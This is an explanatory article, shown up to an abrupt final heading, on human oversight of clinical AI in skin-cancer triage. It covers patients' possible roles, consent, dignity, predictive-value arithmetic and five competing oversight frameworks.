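# The role of patients in human oversight of clinical AI, and how their dignity is protected

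## Clinical AI, human oversight and dignity: the basic ideas

Clinical AI is software, built by machine learning, that informs, makes or carries out decisions about the care of individual patients. In machine learning, a program derives rules from large numbers of past cases, such as photographs of moles with known diagnoses, instead of developers writing the rules by hand. Because the results are sometimes wrong, laws and professional codes require a person, nearly always assumed to be a clinician, to oversee the software. These rules treat patients mostly as the people oversight is meant to benefit. Ethicists, lawyers and hospitals have only begun to work out whether patients should have a larger role in oversight, and how that would affect their dignity.

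### Three levels of automation

How much there is to oversee depends on how much the software does alone. The health lawyer van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, sorts clinical AI into three levels. In skin cancer diagnosis, for example, an assisting system (also called a decision support system) labels a photograph of a mole benign or malignant, and the dermatologist looks at both the photograph and the label before deciding. A partly automated system sorts the photographs itself and shows a clinician only the borderline ones. In a fully automated system, the output takes effect with, in principle, no human involvement.

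In 2024, van Kolfschooten thought full automation was not yet entirely possible, and named insulin pumps and surgical robots as likely cases. Full automation soon reached dermatology. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM, a system from the London company Skin Analytics, is going live in all 18 hospital trusts of the NHS's South East region, which will make it available to another 9 million people. After a GP refers a patient urgently for suspected skin cancer, staff photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens, and DERM returns a suspected diagnosis. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the case, but a dermatologist reviews any case labelled cancer or pre-cancer. DERM is therefore fully automated for one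 group of patients and decision support for the rest.

The level of automation depends on how a hospital uses the software, not on the software alone. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to adopt, allows hospitals to use DERM either alone or with a "second read" by a healthcare professional. NHS England's response, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, suggests that hospitals start with the second read and move to autonomous use once they have confidence in their local practice. For patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is little evidence, the second read should stay for the full three years in which NICE wants more data. Two patients at the same clinic may therefore get different levels of automation from the same program, so anyone who wants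 to know what oversight a patient receives has to ask about the pathway as well as the product.

Software labelled "autonomous" may still need a physician's approval. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's taxonomy for billing codes (revised in May 2026), classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Its lowest grade of "autonomous" covers software that recommends a definitive diagnosis, which a physician must still accept or reject. Van Kolfschooten would call that assisting. Only the two higher grades cover software whose actions go ahead unless somebody stops them.

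### An invented hospital

The hospital in this example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. It uses AI to read photographs of skin lesions from 10,000 patients a year. Of these patients, 2% have skin cancer (the prevalence), so 200 have it and 9,800 do not.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the system's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. At 90% sensitivity, it finds 180 of the 200 cancers and misses 20 (false negatives). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. At 90% specificity, it clears 8,820 of the 9,800 healthy patients and flags the other 980 (false positives, or false alarms).

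| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Cleared | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A flagged patient wants to know how likely it is that she has cancer. Statisticians call this probability the positive predictive value, and from the top row it is 180 ÷ 1,160, or about 15.5%. A patient who hears that the system is "90% accurate" may well conclude that she has a 90% chance of cancer, when the true chance is less than one in six. The chance is this low because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so the 10% of healthy patients flagged in error far outnumber the 90% of sick patients flagged correctly.

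The bottom row, by contrast, can make the system look better than it is. Of the 8,840 patients whom the system clears, 99.8% are free of cancer (the negative predictive value), even though the system misses one cancer in ten. A system that cleared everybody without looking at any photographs would be right 98% of the time. Stanciuc reports a company figure that DERM rules out skin cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. If that is a negative predictive value, as it appears to be, it is not very informative without the prevalence. The company's other figure, that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers, is more informative.

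Real clinics show a pattern similar to the invented one, though the numbers differ. According to NICE, 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer. In the studies its committee considered, DERM's sensitivity ranged from 94% to 100%, while its specificity was above 70% in two studies and only 45% in a third. At 6% prevalence, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 73% specificity would find 570 cancers among the same 10,000 patients, miss 30 and raise 2,538 false alarms. About 18% of the patients it flagged would have cancer.

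The level of automation matters to the 20 patients with missed cancers, because if a dermatologist reads every photograph, each of them has a second chance of having the cancer found. NICE cites an estimate that a second read would raise a sensitivity of 95% to around 98%. However, at two NHS trusts the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed. DERM had missed very few cancers there, so nearly all of those patients must have been free of cancer, but they still took up the specialist time that the software was supposed to save.

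If nobody reads the photographs that DERM clears, only the patient can catch a mistake. The NHS pathway relies on patients to do this. NHS England says that people whom DERM clears are advised to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it keeps changing or worries them. Patients therefore already carry out the last safety check in the most automated version of the service, though few people would call them overseers.

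### Who oversees, and where the patient comes in

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system, understand its outputs well enough to judge them, and can override or stop it. The EU's AI Act lists much the same abilities in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*. A "human in the loop" is a narrower form of oversight in which a person reviews each output before it takes effect. The invented hospital has a human in the loop if a dermatologist checks every photograph before the result goes out. If a team instead audits a sample of cleared cases each month and can switch the system off, the hospital has oversight but no human in the loop.

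Assigning a person to oversee an AI system does not guarantee effective oversight. Clinicians show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or their own judgment contradicts it. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, whose commentary Duke Health summarises in *Comment*, argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical means to intervene. Only the organisation can supply these, and it must do so before oversight can work.

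*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the scholarly literature on who oversees AI in health care. Many texts said the decision-maker must be human without specifying who. In the texts that did specify, Hille and colleagues could distinguish only four kinds of actor. Clinicians came up often, with 25 mentions. Patients appear in this literature occasionally, mainly as people who must be able to consent.

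Patients can have four roles in human oversight, and theorists disagree about which matters most. The most familiar is the person whom oversight protects. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a patient can benefit from this without doing anything or knowing about it.

A patient can also hold rights against the hospital. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) argues that patients should be able to decline AI where law and medicine allow, question a recommendation and obtain human review. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) adds that they should be able to find out who remains accountable for the decision. These rights help only when someone invokes them, so they are least useful to a patient who does not know that software analysed her photograph.

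In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) propose a more demanding role for patients, called co-reasoning, in which they work with the clinician to interpret and test the system's output as well as stating their preferences. Patients need no medical training to do this. If a man asks why the system flagged a mole he has had since childhood, his dermatologist has to find a reason of her own, which makes her less likely to accept the flag without question. Salloch and Eriksen offer co-reasoning as a possible remedy for automation bias, but they support it with argument and some related research, not a trial.

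Finally, patients can sit on the bodies that decide whether and how a hospital uses the system. They can influence the decision but can't veto it. NICE's committee on DERM had lay members, who preferred face-to-face assessment and worried that cancers would be missed if the software ran without a professional's review. The committee still allowed automated use, with conditions.

### Consent to care, consent to data processing, and shared decisions

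In health law, informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care after a professional has explained its nature, its risks and the alternatives. Van Kolfschooten describes a conversation tailored to the individual patient, in which the professional must give enough information without overwhelming them. The patient must also have a real alternative to choose. At the invented hospital, a dermatologist who proposes to cut out a flagged mole must explain to the patient what the operation involves, what scar it may leave and what could happen if they wait.

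Consent to data processing is a separate concept. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it is one of several legal grounds on which an organisation may handle personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. But a hospital need not ask for consent if it can rely on another ground, such as public interest, and the GDPR does not require it to offer a patient who refuses any other treatment.

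Consent to data processing is separate from informed consent to medical care. The hospital may be entitled to analyse a photograph without the patient's consent to data processing and still need informed consent before the biopsy. A patient who agrees to the analysis of an image has not agreed to the biopsy by doing so. It is less clear whether the AI reading itself requires informed consent. Van Kolfschooten finds it uncertain whether European health law obliges clinicians to disclose each use of AI, whereas NICE and NHS England both want informed consent before DERM analyses a lesion.

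Consent can also mean only agreeing to someone else's plan. In shared decision-making, the clinician and patient make the plan together, using the best available evidence and the patient's own values. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a flagged mole on the cheek is probably harmless, and could either remove it now or photograph it again in three months. Research can help estimate the risk of waiting, but only the patient can say whether three months of worry would be worse than a scar on the face. Salloch and Eriksen think that even shared decision-making involves patients too little, because it treats them as sources of preferences and leaves the facts to the clinician. They want patients to question the flag as well.

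### Three senses of dignity

Nearly everyone in this debate appeals to dignity, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Broadly, a person's dignity is their standing as someone who should be treated as an end in themselves and as able to reason, never merely as an object or a case.

The philosophical root is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which holds that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A hospital that uses a patient's photograph to improve its software uses her as a means, but this need not be wrong if it also treats her as someone with purposes and a mind of her own. Salloch and Eriksen focus on the side of Kant that concerns the mind. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they see people who reason together as "fellow workers" who listen to each other and try to see the point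 of what each contributes. On this view, a hospital that diagnoses a patient correctly can still fail to respect her dignity if it gives her no reasons that she could examine or dispute.

In law, dignity is a norm that binds states and institutions. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, obliges ratifying states to protect the dignity and identity of all human beings in the use of biology and medicine, and makes free and informed consent the general rule for any intervention. The United Kingdom has not ratified it. Provisions this broad seldom decide specific cases, such as one about a skin photograph, and take effect mainly through narrower rights. Van Kolfschooten traces patients' rights as a whole to human dignity,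 and notes that the EU rule against purely automated decisions that preceded the GDPR's was meant partly to stop institutions from treating people as objects.

Dignity also concerns patients' experience, including whether they feel that someone has seen and heard them. Van Kolfschooten warns that automation may make care impersonal and reduce people to numbers. Similarly, in the foreword to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, the commission's chairs report that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human connection and human oversight. But when evaluators interviewed 21 people who had been offered an assessment with DERM, they found high satisfaction, above all with the speed, though it mattered to some that a professional would also look.

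A hospital can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. A kind nurse may leave a patient feeling heard even though nobody can explain why the software flagged his mole, and the visit would count as a success in a satisfaction survey. Another hospital may send a patient a letter that meets every legal duty, including reasons and a phone number for complaints, and she may still feel like a case number.

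## Choosing a role for patients: the competing frameworks

A hospital that wants to respect its patients' dignity has to decide what, if anything, it expects them to do about clinical AI. The literature gives five answers. Clinicians can oversee the software on patients' behalf. Patients can hold rights against its use, reason about its outputs with their clinicians, or share power over which systems the hospital adopts. Or the hospital can judge oversight by its results, and take clinicians out of individual decisions wherever that improves them. Some of these approaches combine easily, but they compete for staff time, and defenders of each tend to doubt that one of the others works.

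### Clinicians oversee and patients are protected

Regulators mostly favour having clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. The American Medical Association takes a similar position in *Why doctors should be at the heart of AI clinical workflows*.

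The best argument for this position holds even if software is more accurate than doctors. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an essay by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. They still want a clinician to answer for treatment, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. At the invented skin-lesion hospital, a dermatologist would decide whether to cut out a flagged mole even if the software read photographs better than she did.

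Patients in interviews largely agree that a physician should stay involved. "There has to be a physician behind it," said one participant in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), 12 of 20 patients and 10 of 11 health professionals said that physicians should talk through the findings, comfort the patient and not follow the algorithm blindly. Interviews like these show what patients want from physicians, but they can't show whether physicians catch the software's mistakes.

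Toro-Tobon and colleagues think that physicians often won't overrule an AI tool when they disagree with it. In their example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and face liability if the software turns out to be right. Accepting the flag is easier. The hospital therefore needs to give its dermatologists time to disagree with the software and protect them when they do so reasonably. This approach places no demands on patients, but it also gets no help from them when a dermatologist accepts the software's mistake.

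### Patients hold rights against AI use

In 2020, the ethicists Søren Holm and Thomas Ploug defended a patient's right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They also want patients to be able to obtain an explanation and contest a decision. *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making* (Holm and Ploug, 2024) describes these as options that a patient may take up or ignore.

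One reason to prefer rights is that they don't depend on the clinician noticing a problem. Researchers who study oversight usually ask whether the judge or physician using an AI system still uses sound judgment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that this focuses on the wrong person, since someone else has to live with the decision. A patient with rights can start a review herself, even if her dermatologist sees no need for one.

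The skin-lesion hospital would have to tell patients about the software before anyone photographs the lesion, offer another route to those who decline, and appoint someone to review disputed results. If one patient in twenty declined, the hospital would need to provide 500 assessments a year without the software. The right to refuse is worth little if patients who use it have to wait months to see a dermatologist.

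Rights also suit some patients better than others. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), an interview study, found that patients coped with AI either by relying on people they considered experts or by accepting or refusing the technology outright. The researchers worried that both habits lead to passivity, because patients come to feel they can do little to change or improve AI. A right of refusal serves a patient who wants no AI, but it offers less to one who welcomes the software and wants her dermatologist to use it well.

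### Patients as fellow workers

Co-reasoning is meant for that second patient. Salloch and Eriksen begin by objecting that the law requires a human in the loop but leaves unclear what that human should do. Their answer draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who reads Kant's account of reason as political. On her reading, when people disagree, with no guarantee that their views will ever fit together and no ruler entitled to settle the matter, a claim can serve as a reason only if the others can follow it and challenge it. Someone who relies on power to back a claim has stopped reasoning with them. O'Neill's "fellow workers" avoid this by trying to think from everyone else's standpoint.

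If a dermatologist tells a patient only that the computer flagged his mole as suspicious, she has cited an authority, and he can do little except trust it or not. If she says instead that the border is irregular and the colour uneven, he can look for himself and tell her the mole has looked that way since childhood.

Salloch and Eriksen think that shared decision-making falls short of this, and they object to two words common in writing about it. Talk of "empowering" patients suggests that clinicians bring patients up to the standard of responsible agents, while patients do nothing comparable for clinicians. Talk of "preferences" ignores the possibility that a patient might be right about something. If a woman says that her mole darkened over the summer, she is giving evidence that a single photograph cannot contain, and a clinician who treats her statement as a preference loses that evidence.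 Patients also contribute by asking questions and testing their own understanding.

Clinicians who disregard what patients know commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone in her capacity as a knower. Software can make this easier. Some programs predict a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and a clinician who believes the score over the patient may deny painkillers to someone in real pain. A similar problem arises in psychiatry if clinicians give a system's inferences from a patient's digital data more weight than her own account of her mind.

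Patients can also correct clinicians' beliefs about patients. Salloch and Eriksen cite a clinician who, while testing a shared decision-making tool, doubted that patients could grasp "uncertainty". Asking patients is the obvious way to check this factual claim.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a related idea, a diagnostic team of patient, clinician and AI, and suggests that the three together may fill gaps that any two would leave. *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* (2025) takes up Salloch and Eriksen's proposal as a way to strengthen patients' moral agency. Some patients also want a shared role. Participants in *AI in Neurological Health Care* (2026) spoke of "partnership" with their consultants, though they were well aware that the consultants held the power.

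### Integrating principles instead of weighing them

The same article contains a second proposal, about ethical principles. Guidelines for AI usually list several principles, such as accuracy, explainability and autonomy, that readers should balance when they conflict. Salloch and Eriksen, following O'Neill, object that nobody has a scale for comparing them, so nobody can work out how many correct diagnoses equal one good explanation.

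O'Neill wants people to integrate principles instead. She compares them to a set of equations, which we can often solve only once we know enough of the constraints. A clinician normally has to satisfy many principles at once, and uses each to work out what the others require in the case at hand. Doing very well on one does not excuse neglecting another. In O'Neill's example, great success in obtaining consent does not make up for substandard care. On her view, an emergency operation on an unconscious patient shows the limit of consent, rather than the duty to help outweighing it, because the concerns that consent protects do not arise in the usual way.

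The dispute over accuracy and explainability shows why this matters. Two citizens' juries found that people value explanations less in health care than elsewhere, especially when accuracy is at stake. Salloch and Eriksen argue against giving up explainability on these grounds, because doing so treats explanation as one fixed thing, such as an account of the causes behind a diagnosis. The duty to explain remains, but what must be explained depends on the listener. A patient may need only to hear that the system finds patterns in images labelled by experts, or that its designers set it to avoid missing cancers even if that meant more false alarms. A hospital can explain that much even about a very opaque program.

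Integration is helpful until the principles conflict. Suppose the invented hospital can buy an opaque program with 95% sensitivity or a transparent one with 90%. The transparent program would miss 10 more cancers a year, and reinterpreting "explanation" would not change that. Salloch and Eriksen accept that some dilemmas will remain and that reasonable people will disagree about them. They would refer such choices to bodies that represent patients, staff and administrators. Integration therefore leaves fewer trade-offs than weighing does, but it provides no method for making those that remain.

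### Do patients' questions make clinicians think harder?

The article's most practical claim is that patients' questions could reduce automation bias. The proposed mechanism comes from research on accountability. People tend to think in a more balanced way when they know they must give reasons but don't know which kinds.

Salloch and Eriksen themselves report the main evidence against this. Earlier attempts to make users of decision support more accountable, or to teach doctors about automation bias, had little success. Letting clinicians experience a system's failures helped somewhat, but mainly with recommendations of the same kind. Salloch and Eriksen argue that patients may do better because a conversation "potentially exerts a different and more dynamic kind of pressure".

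Patients' questions can be a useful check on a clinician's judgment. A clinician can prepare a stock answer for a supervisor who will review her decision next month, but a patient may ask anything, and she has to answer immediately. However, patients are easier to satisfy than supervisors, because most cannot tell an independent judgment from a rationalisation. A dermatologist who has already accepted an incorrect flag from an AI system can point to a lesion's irregular border and sound convincing.

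More thought also does little to help clinicians who cannot see the AI's error. In a randomised study of 48 physicians, described by Neely (2026) in *A human in the loop is not a control*, those who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the rest. Salloch and Eriksen partly concede this point, accepting that doctors may lack the information to justify an output. They suggest that screens show the relevant data beside the recommendation and that institutions expect patients to take part. They doubt that the data would be enough without the patients.

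They report no trial of this combination, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could show dermatologists lesions alongside AI outputs that are sometimes deliberately wrong, brief half of the actors playing patients to ask for reasons, and count how often the dermatologists rejected the wrong outputs. They would also have to count rejections of correct outputs, since a patient who dreads a biopsy might persuade a dermatologist to dismiss a correct flag. Research on patient participation seldom measures effects this directly. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* (2026), a scoping review, found that studies rarely defined patient empowerment as an outcome in advance.

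On the evidence Salloch and Eriksen offer, a hospital can adopt co-reasoning because this approach treats patients as people who can follow and test an argument. The hospital should not yet count co-reasoning as a safeguard against error, and it should not cut a second read on the assumption that patients will ask good questions.

### Objections to co-reasoning

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published 17 commentaries on the article. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists all of them, along with Salloch and Eriksen's response, *Some Extensions of the Loop* (2024). Salloch and Eriksen had anticipated some of the objections when they wrote the article.

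Co-reasoning may be too demanding, especially for patients with limited capacity to decide for themselves. Salloch and Eriksen reply that medical practice already contains the beginnings of it, and that many failures result from its absence. They add that clinicians should balance co-reasoning with other concerns, including efficiency. This second reply makes the duty less demanding, but if clinicians can do less co-reasoning whenever they are busy, the duty may require little of them.

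They admit that co-reasoning is vague. Its requirements depend on the stage of care, the treatment and the patient group, so one setting may need a checklist, another a redesigned interface and a third an educational programme. This is reasonable as philosophy but awkward for an inspector, because almost any hospital could claim to practise co-reasoning. The skin-lesion hospital would have to write its own standard, which might require the dermatologist to give one reason of her own for each biopsy and to record anything the patient said that bears on the diagnosis.

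*Co-Reasoning in Context* (Smith, Lang and Hurley, 2024) separates ideal from non-ideal cases for co-reasoning in critical care, where time is a particular difficulty. An intensive-care patient may be sedated when an alert sounds, and the team may have only minutes to act. Salloch and Eriksen's discussion of consent in emergencies suggests that co-reasoning reaches its limit there, and that the duty to reason with the patient returns when she wakes. By then the team has already acted on the alert, so co-reasoning cannot have protected her from that decision, though it may still influence the next one.

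Holm and Ploug use the example of their car mechanic to argue that unequal knowledge is not in itself unjust. Training as a mechanic in Denmark takes four and a half years, and nobody suffers an injustice because the mechanic knows more about gearboxes or simplifies his account of the fault. He would do wrong if he refused to explain, or responded badly to a polite challenge. But the owner may still just leave the car in the morning and collect it in the evening. Similarly, professionals may have to make co-reasoning possible, but patients have no obligation to take part.

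Salloch and Eriksen say they do not deny that doctors and patients have unequal knowledge, and they have a fair answer to that concern because they ask patients for questions, not expertise. They are less clear about whether patients are obliged to take part. They write that partnership with the doctor involves "a joint commitment toward practicing good judgment", which implies more than an option. Holm and Ploug's position seems better for a hospital, which can require dermatologists to invite questions but should not require patients to ask any.

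Holm and Ploug also argue that if conversation improves a doctor's reasoning, it should do so whether or not a computer is involved, so the case for co-reasoning has little to do with AI in particular. They are right, though automation bias may make such conversation more necessary. Their stronger criticism concerns Salloch and Eriksen's claim that trust is the "success condition" of an explanation. A clinician who applied this standard would mention the features of a system that reassure patients and omit those that don't, which would be deceptive. A better test is whether the explanation helps the patient judge how far to rely on the result. Telling the patient at the invented hospital that fewer than one in six flagged patients has cancer would pass that test, whatever its effect on her trust in the software.

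Patients also differ, and McDougall (2024), in *Patient Diversity and Collaborative Co-Reasoning*, asks whether being a fellow worker is right for all of them. It plainly doesn't appeal to all of them. One man in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) said of the experts, "I have no need to question the assessments they make." A participant in *Community perspectives on health AI* (2026), by contrast, wanted the patient or a representative always to make the final decision. A clinician who pressed the first man for his thoughts on the software's output would not obviously show him more respect. But a hospital that waits for patients to volunteer their thoughts will mostly hear from confident ones.

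Less confident patients may benefit from using their own AI tools. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of patients who used language models while seeking care, found that the models helped them negotiate with doctors instead of accepting what they were told. But the patients' lack of medical knowledge could keep them from spotting the models' errors. A patient may therefore bring a chatbot's mistakes to the appointment along with its good questions, and the dermatologist then has to check the chatbot's output as well as the clinical AI's.

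### Answerable without being liable

Salloch and Eriksen take most seriously the objection that co-reasoning places too much responsibility on patients. They answer it with the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between answerability and accountability. To treat someone as answerable is to address her as a person who can respond to reasons and reflect on her claims. To hold her accountable is to treat her as a proper target for sanctions or other consequences if things go wrong. Co-reasoning makes patients answerable but is not supposed to add to their liability.

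Suppose software flags a mole, and the dermatologist wants to remove it but the patient would rather wait three months. The dermatologist may ask him why and tell him his reason is poor, which treats him as answerable for his choice. But if he waits and the mole turns out to be cancer, the hospital must not use the conversation to excuse faulty software or a careless reading of the photograph.

The distinction is clear in theory, but a hospital's records can blur it. A note such as "AI result discussed, patient agreed to wait" records a conversation, but a defence lawyer may later use it to shift blame to the patient. Patients may also blame themselves, regardless of who is legally liable. The NHS already gives patients a task with serious consequences when it advises them to keep watching a lesion that the software has cleared, though nobody calls them liable. A careful hospital would record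 the dermatologist's own conclusion as well as what she told the patient, so that the patient's agreement never replaces her judgment.

Clinicians face the same danger more directly. *Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?* (Ranisch, 2024) raises the possibility that the human in the loop is mainly there to take the blame. Giubilini (2025) explains in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that philosophers usually hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had some power over the result. A dermatologist who cannot tell how the software reached its result may fail the first condition, and one with no time to check it may fail the second. Wiliński and Ranisch later argued in *Meaningful Responsibilisation* that physicians should be held responsible only if they have enough knowledge to fulfil their duties and strict standards define what those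 duties are and where they end.

Surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) show that the public mostly blames physicians for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. A physician in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) expected to carry the responsibility even if the system had made the decision. Co-reasoning could make physicians' position worse, because once they have given a patient their own reasons for following the software, the decision looks much more like theirs, even if the software was at fault. A hospital that asks clinicians to justify AI outputs to patients should therefore settle in advance what it and the developer will be responsible for.

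### Patients share power over which systems are used

Before a patient sees the dermatologist, other people have made most of the important decisions, such as which software to buy, where to set its threshold and which patients get a second read. Several commentators therefore look beyond the consultation. Griffen and Owens (2024) propose a participatory system of governance in place of the "human in the loop", and Zheng and colleagues (2024) speak of a "human in power". In *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, Herzog and Branford (2025) argue that what patients and medical staff know should inform the development of decision support as well as its use. They warn that these systems can otherwise shut both groups out of reasoning that good practice depends on.

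The threshold is one decision that no single patient can influence. Suppose the skin-lesion hospital made its software more cautious, so that sensitivity rose from 90% to 95% and specificity fell from 90% to 80%. It would find 10 more cancers a year and raise 980 more false alarms, so for each extra cancer found, 98 more people would be frightened and need extra appointments. A dermatologist has no special authority to decide whether that is worth it, and a patient who raises the question in the clinic is too late, because the threshold is already set for everyone.

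To share this power, the hospital would have to involve patients before it signs the contract, show them figures like these in plain language, and let their views change the decision. When this fails, it is usually because patients have a seat on the committee but no influence. Representatives may also speak mainly for people like themselves. Patients with darker skin, for whom there is little evidence on DERM, have the most to lose if nobody on the committee asks about them. Even a well-run committee doesn't give individual patients anyone to ask about their own moles.

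### Oversight judged by its outcomes

All the answers so far assume that human involvement protects patients, or at least does them no harm. *What Do We Do with Physicians When Autonomous AI-Enabled Workflow is Better* (Abramoff and Char, 2024) raises the opposite possibility in its title. There is no obvious way to answer it with co-reasoning. In their response to the commentaries, Salloch and Eriksen define decision support as a means of enhancing medical decisions, and if the software decides alone, there is no clinician's decision to enhance.

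Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues make the fullest recent case for this view in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) sets out their evidence. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. In a test on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

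The evidence on combining humans and AI bears more directly on oversight. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved on human performance where humans alone beat the AI, but having a human check the AI's work made results worse where the AI alone was better. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that this is because experts tend to distrust algorithms, even when told the algorithms are more accurate, and because doctors who rely on AI may lose skills of their own. If so, a dermatologist who checks a more accurate system will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

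The essay has limits, some of which it states. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies still found physicians matching or exceeding AI. But many of the studies tested older models, so they probably understate what current AI can do. Two authors also have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. A hospital should therefore want figures from its own clinic, though none of this shows that the essay is wrong.

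Those figures may not settle the matter. In the invented hospital, the software clears 8,840 patients, of whom 20 have cancer. NICE estimates that a second read raises sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which implies that it catches three in five missed cancers, or 12 of the 20. If dermatologists also overturned 40% of the discharges, as at one of the NHS trusts, they would call back 3,536 people, or about 295 for each extra cancer found. Someone who counts only missed cancers will keep the second read, but may drop it if they also count worry, scars from needless biopsies and the longer queue for everyone else. Somebody therefore has to choose which outcomes matter before using them to decide whether a clinician belongs in the loop, and patients have at least as good a claim to make that choice as anyone.

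The physician Sumant Ranji sees another reason for caution in medicine's decades of experience with measuring quality. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his reply to the essay, he points out that medicine has long judged quality by structures and processes as well as outcomes. A missed melanoma may go unnoticed for a long time, and until it is found, the discharge looks like a success.

A hospital that does remove the clinician needs rules for doing so. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels of autonomy: informing, advising, preparing actions that a human confirms, acting alone within set bounds, and managing care adaptively. The most important boundary here is between the third and fourth levels, where the software begins to act without a human authorising each case, as when a program discharges patients on its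 own. Liu and Liu would have the hospital first write down what the software may do and under which conditions, link that authority to evidence from its own use, and reduce or suspend it when the conditions fail. They also treat greater autonomy as optional and think some tasks may be best left at the advisory level.

Many patients would object even to a system with excellent results. Asked whether AI should make medical decisions about his treatment, a 71-year-old man in *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026) answered, "Yes, together with the doctor, yes—on its own, no." He might change his mind if he learned that the doctor's involvement made the results worse. But he might not if he wants the doctor to answer for the decision, as Parsons and Rodman also do.

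### Comparing the five frameworks

The level of automation limits which roles patients can have, because co-reasoning requires a clinician. If the invented hospital lets its software discharge patients without a clinician, 8,840 of its 10,000 patients never see one, and only the 1,160 with flagged lesions can be co-reasoners. For everyone else, the hospital has to rely on rights that patients can use from home, on patients' influence over the threshold and on honest monitoring of results. Where a dermatologist sees every patient, co-reasoning takes little more than a few minutes of conversation, and the hospital can offer it without waiting for proof that it reduces errors.

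| Framework | The patient's task | What the institution must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians oversee, patients are protected | None, beyond ordinary consent to care | Time, knowledge and authority for clinicians to disagree with the software, and protection when they do | The clinician approves wrong outputs and takes the blame for them |
| Patients hold rights against AI use | To decide whether to refuse, question or contest | Notice, a real alternative and someone to review disputes | Few patients know of the rights, or refusal means a long wait |
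| Patients are co-reasoners | To ask for reasons and report what they know, if they wish | Consultation time, usable information about the system and clinicians who invite questions | The clinician rationalises the output, or only confident patients take part |
| Patients share power over systems | To help decide what the hospital buys and how it sets the system up | A part in decisions before purchase, plain figures and real influence | Representatives attend but change nothing |
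| Oversight is judged by outcomes | None in each case, though patients can help choose which outcomes count | Local data on results, limits on what the software may do and power to suspend it | The hospital measures what is easy to count, and nobody answers to the patient |

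## Giving clinicians the means to oversee

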